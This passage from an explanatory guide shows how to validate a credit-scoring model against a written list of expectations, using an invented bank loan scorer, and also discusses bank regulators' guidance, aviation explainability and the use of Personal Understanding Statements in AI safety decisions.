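Having a story that explains what a model relies on is not much better. In another well-known example, LIME's developers showed that a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. The explanation seems easy, since wolves often live in snowy places. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow, and had to look it up. They suggest the story would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

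Anyone who relies on intuition to judge a model needs a default for whether to keep or reject strange rules. The computer scientists whom Selbst and Barocas discuss would generally keep a rule unless it is obviously wrong. Some legal scholars would reject it unless someone can explain it, at least when it disadvantages a protected group. Restricting models to causal relationships would not avoid this choice, because the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation.

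### What records of development can add

Selbst and Barocas want developers to document their decisions. They imagine a credit-scoring model that uses social media data and predicts default reliably, but has worse results for Black applicants. Some of those applicants sue, and an engineer has to explain in court how social media relates to credit. The engineer can only answer that the two are correlated in the data.

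With good records, the engineer could explain why the team used the social media data. The team might have built the model with and without the data and found that including it reduced the racial disparity. Or it might have found that more obvious inputs worked equally well but were too expensive to collect. A court could consider either reason, although neither explains why social media activity predicts default.

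The records should cover the developers' aims and constraints, how these affected the model, and how people use its output. One lender may want to minimise defaults, another to maximise profit, and a third to reach people whom other lenders overlook. Lenders can also use the same score differently. One might refuse everyone with a risk above 50%, while another has its officers review applicants between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could use an accurate score to find people who will accept excessive interest rates, and anyone can see that this is wrong without examining the model.

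One can reply to Selbst and Barocas that people need not judge rules by intuition, even if they usually do. The bank wrote its expectation list before anyone examined the scorer, and the list rules out any effect of the branch code. The bank can therefore conclude that the scorer has failed without a story about Hilltop. If it finds a pattern that isn't covered by the list, it can look for a test that would distinguish between the possible explanations.

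Development records are also incomplete, because they explain the developers' choices but not necessarily why a pattern exists in the world. A team could document every decision behind a pneumonia model and still not know why asthma patients survived more often.

This reply works best for requirements that the bank can decide on, such as ignoring the branch code. Other expectations are themselves intuitions, such as the belief that more debt means more risk, and the bank may lack the data to test a strange pattern. Selbst and Barocas accept that no statistical measure can replace intuition as a check, and that some models will remain hard to judge even with full documentation. The bank should therefore decide what it can in advance, and use both tests and development records for the rest.

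### Matching the account with the expectation list

The comparison itself is fairly mechanical. The validator takes one expectation at a time, finds the part of the account that bears on it, and gives it one of four marks:

- Met: the account agrees with the expectation, and this part of the account has passed a test of faithfulness.
- Violated: the validator has found what the list defines as failure and has confirmed it on the scorer itself.
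- Undecided: there is relevant evidence, but it is weak or contradictory, or the expectation is too vague to apply.
- Not covered: the account contains nothing that bears on the expectation.

A validator can easily mistake a requirement that is "not covered" for one that is "met". Suppose the bank's account ranks inputs by importance, with debt near the top. The ranking cannot show whether more debt ever lowers a score, but a validator who sees debt high on the list may assume that the scorer treats debt sensibly and move on.

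The validator should write the evidence beside each mark, because "met" could be based on a proof for every possible application, a search through all the real applicants, or a sample of 50. After finishing the list, the validator should reread the account for anything that matches no expectation.

### Telling a discovery from a shortcut

In this invented example, the bank's scorer gives higher scores to people with more debt until debt reaches 30,000, when a typical applicant's score falls from 18 to 10. This violates the expectation that more debt never lowers the score. But that expectation rests on a belief about borrowers, and the drop may reflect a real pattern that contradicts the belief.

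The bank starts by finding out how the borrowers in its data who owe more than 30,000 got their loans. Since 2023, a senior officer has had to approve every such loan, and the officers have accepted only people with a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not. The scorer's inputs don't include whether a borrower has a guarantor. Large debts may therefore look safe only because everyone in the records who had them also had a guarantor.

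The bank then asks its loan officers, who suggest a different reason. People who owe that much usually have a mortgage, so another lender has already checked them thoroughly. If this is right, the scorer has learned a real pattern.

The officers' explanation sounds plausible, but so did the story about wolves and snow. One way to check the value of such explanations is to show some of the experts the reverse pattern. If they explain it just as readily, their explanations are useful as ideas to test but not as evidence.

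The bank then looks for a case in which the two explanations lead to different predictions. If mortgage checks are the reason, people with large debts should also have been safe before 2023, when they didn't need a guarantor. The bank's older records, which it did not use in training, include 60 borrowers who owed between 30,000 and 40,000 and had no guarantor. The scorer predicts a default risk of about 10% for them, so about six should have defaulted, but 15 did. If the true risk were 10%, the chance of 15 or more defaults would be less than 1 in 1,000.

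A recession probably doesn't explain the extra defaults, because in the same older records, borrowers who owed slightly less than 30,000 defaulted about as often as similar borrowers do now. The bank concludes that the scorer uses large debts as a proxy for having a guarantor. It would therefore badly underestimate the risk of a heavily indebted applicant without a guarantor.

When no such test is available, it is reasonable to keep a strange pattern in a film recommender and watch what happens. For loans, the bank's rule requires it to explain any large effect before the scorer can pass. This is the cautious default, but Selbst and Barocas warn that some of the patterns it excludes might have reduced discrimination. Before deciding whether to remove a pattern, the bank should at least measure how removing it affects accuracy and different groups of applicants.

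### The completed table for the loan scorer

The table shows the result of the whole check, again with invented findings. The bank has ten branches, and 150 of the 1,000 people in its records had never borrowed before.

| Expectation | Finding | Evidence | Mark | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments raise the score substantially. | Three missed payments add at least 5 points for 812 of the 850 people with a payment history. | A new run for each person with the history changed | Met | Approve |
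| The branch code has no effect when finances stay the same. | Moving someone to or from Hilltop changes the score by up to 60 points. Moves among the other nine branches change it by at most 0.4. | Every branch for every person, or 10,000 runs | Violated | Repair and re-check |
| More debt never lowers the score. | The score falls by about 8 points when debt passes 30,000. | A separate curve for each person, and 60 older loans | Violated | Repair and re-check |
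| More income never raises the score. | None of the curves rises. | A separate curve for each person | Met | Approve |
| For first-time borrowers, the scorer relies on income and debt. | Scores vary with both, but an empty payment history adds 6 points, as much as one missed payment. | New runs for the 150 first-time borrowers | Undecided | Restrict the use |
| The scorer works in much the same way after each yearly retraining. | Only one version exists. | None yet | Not covered | Approve until the first retraining |

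The result for first-time borrowers is undecided because the bank's list defines failure as an empty history having "the same effect as missed payments", without saying how many. The scorer treats an empty history like one missed payment but not like three. Someone who has not seen the result should decide what the bank meant. Until then, officers can assess first-time borrowers without the score.

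The bank has to know where the Hilltop penalty came from to repair it properly. Staff at Hilltop recorded a default whenever a payment was 30 days late, while other branches waited 90 days. The records therefore list 14 of the 20 Hilltop borrowers as having defaulted, but only two (10%) defaulted by the 90-day rule, about the same rate as elsewhere.

If the bank only deleted the branch code, the 12 false defaults would stay in the training data and raise the scores of people with similar finances at every branch. The bank therefore corrects the records before it removes the code. It also adds the older loans, so that the scorer can learn how people with large debts repay when they have no guarantor. After retraining, the bank goes through the whole list again, because the new parameters could change any of the results. Testing the effect of changing the code can no longer reveal a problem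 once the code is gone, so the bank also compares Hilltop applicants with similar people at other branches, in case another input has taken the code's place.

The overall verdict is to repair this scorer and check it again. This verdict is not an average of the six rows, because sensible treatment of income does not make up for the Hilltop penalty.

Restricting the model's use works only if staff can recognise the excluded cases before they look at the score. For example, they can easily recognise first-time borrowers, but not "people whose score is misleading".

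The bank should reject the scorer if it cannot find the cause of a serious violation, or if a vendor refuses to correct one. It should also reject a repaired scorer that is less accurate than its current method.

### How bank regulators treat this work

US regulators would treat this comparison mainly as part of the review of conceptual soundness. That review is one of the three parts of validation in SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance, which replaced SR 11-7 from 2011.

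Selbst and Barocas used the 2011 guidance as an example of how much regulators rely on intuition. Its passage on outcomes analysis called for experts to "check the intuition behind the outcomes". The corresponding passage in SR 26-2 refers to the "reasonableness and appropriateness" of the results. The new wording does not specify how to decide what is reasonable, so a bank still needs its own list.

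The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. People outside the team that trained the loan scorer should therefore help fill in the table. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before it has been validated, the regulators suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

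Although SR 26-2 is not enforceable, supervisors may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the same guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The bulletin mentions plans to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

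### Explainability in aviation

Explanation is more prominent in aviation, where a faulty system can kill people. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats transparency and explainability as one of the main themes of its work on trustworthy AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes this theme as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. How much explanation they need depends on the safety risk and the circumstances.

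The definition links explanation to intended function, which is close to comparing an account with a purpose. The agency also suggests that authorities ask an applicant what the system should not be used for. The bank could add such exclusions to its own list, for example that nobody may use the score to set interest rates.

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 places explainability for development and for analysis after a flight or other operation under AI assurance, and explainability during operation under human factors. A global account seems most useful to developers and investigators, who have time to study it, whereas a pilot in flight needs a much shorter explanation.

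The agency also classifies systems by how people work with them. A system that helps a person decide is at level 1, and one that makes decisions automatically under human oversight is at level 2. By analogy, the loan scorer would move from level 1 to level 2 if the bank let it refuse applicants automatically, with officers supervising instead of deciding.

None of this is final. The concept paper is meant to show applicants what the agency is likely to expect, and a proposed new version appeared in June 2026. The agency published its first proposed regulations on AI in November 2025 but, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, had not yet responded to the public comments by September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

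### Whether the decision-maker understands the account

The head of lending might approve the scorer without understanding the table. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about the most advanced AI systems. Developers of these systems may write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to use. A good safety case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system. This is less certain now that teams work under time pressure and AI tools can write documents that merely look coherent.

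Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, which others can examine and challenge. In it, the decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of an alternative.

For each of these, the decision-maker has to show five abilities. At the bank, the head of lending might have to do the following for the safety argument:

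- Reason: trace how the evidence about Hilltop leads to the verdict.
- Explain: describe the verdict in plain words to a branch manager.
- Predict: work out what would happen to the verdict if the 60 older loans turned out to be unreliable.
- Challenge: suggest a fault that the check could have missed.
- Revise: decide which findings would have to change before the bank could approve the scorer.

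No one can understand everything in a long technical argument, so decision-makers may rely on other people's understanding. They must state where they do so and why they trust those people.

The statement also includes a record of what the decision-maker does not understand. For each item, the decision-maker notes how much of it they understand and whether the decision depends on understanding it. The head of lending's record might look like this:

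| Item | How well understood | Does the decision depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the training algorithm adjusts the parameters | Only its role | No | Record the gap and go ahead |
| Why 60 older loans are enough to reject the debt pattern | Partly | Yes | Learn more, or rely on a statistician and give the reason |
| How the scorer would behave in a recession | Not at all | Yes | Do not approve it for use in a recession |

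This record is useful even without the rest of the method because it separates harmless gaps from those that should stop a decision. Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to write down any unease about the argument and treat it as a reason to look for awkward facts that someone has left out.

They describe several ways to test understanding. A decision-maker could retell part of the formal argument as a story, defend the case without help from AI, or respond to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a flaw.

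Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots, and to the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that they could write the statements and design suitable tests, and that doing so led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. But they have not tried the tests on decision-makers, so there is no evidence yet that the tests are practical or can distinguish people who understand an argument from people who have only rehearsed it.

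### When a verdict lapses

A verdict applies to one version of the scorer, used by certain people, with certain data and for a stated purpose. If any of these changes, the bank has to check whether the verdict still holds.

Retraining has the clearest effect because it produces a new set of parameters, so the bank should go through the whole list each time it retrains the model. Most of this takes little work if the bank has kept the programs that tried every branch and drew the curves. The first retraining also gives the bank a second version to compare with the original, so it can finally check the expectation about stability.

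A change in who uses the scoring model, or how, can invalidate a verdict even if the model stays the same. An experienced officer may notice when a score makes no sense and overrule it, while a new employee might follow every score. If the bank's approval of the model relied on officers assessing first-time borrowers themselves, that approval no longer holds once the bank automates decisions.

Changes in the data are harder to notice. If a branch starts to include a housing allowance in the incomes it records, the meaning of "income" changes there, even though the scorer's formula stays the same. The bank can watch for this by comparing each branch's incomes, debts and payment histories with those in the training records every month.

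A new use requires a new purpose and a new list. The US regulators warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and recommend further analysis and a review of existing controls. For example, the bank would need a new check before using the score to set interest rates.

If the scorer comes from a vendor, the bank may not know when it changes. To check, the bank can run the same few hundred applications through the scorer every month. If the scorer normally gives the same application the same score, any difference means the vendor has changed something. The bank should also give the verdict an expiry date, in case nobody notices a change. Two years would be a sensible limit, because by then the bank will know how the first loans it approved with the scorer turned out.
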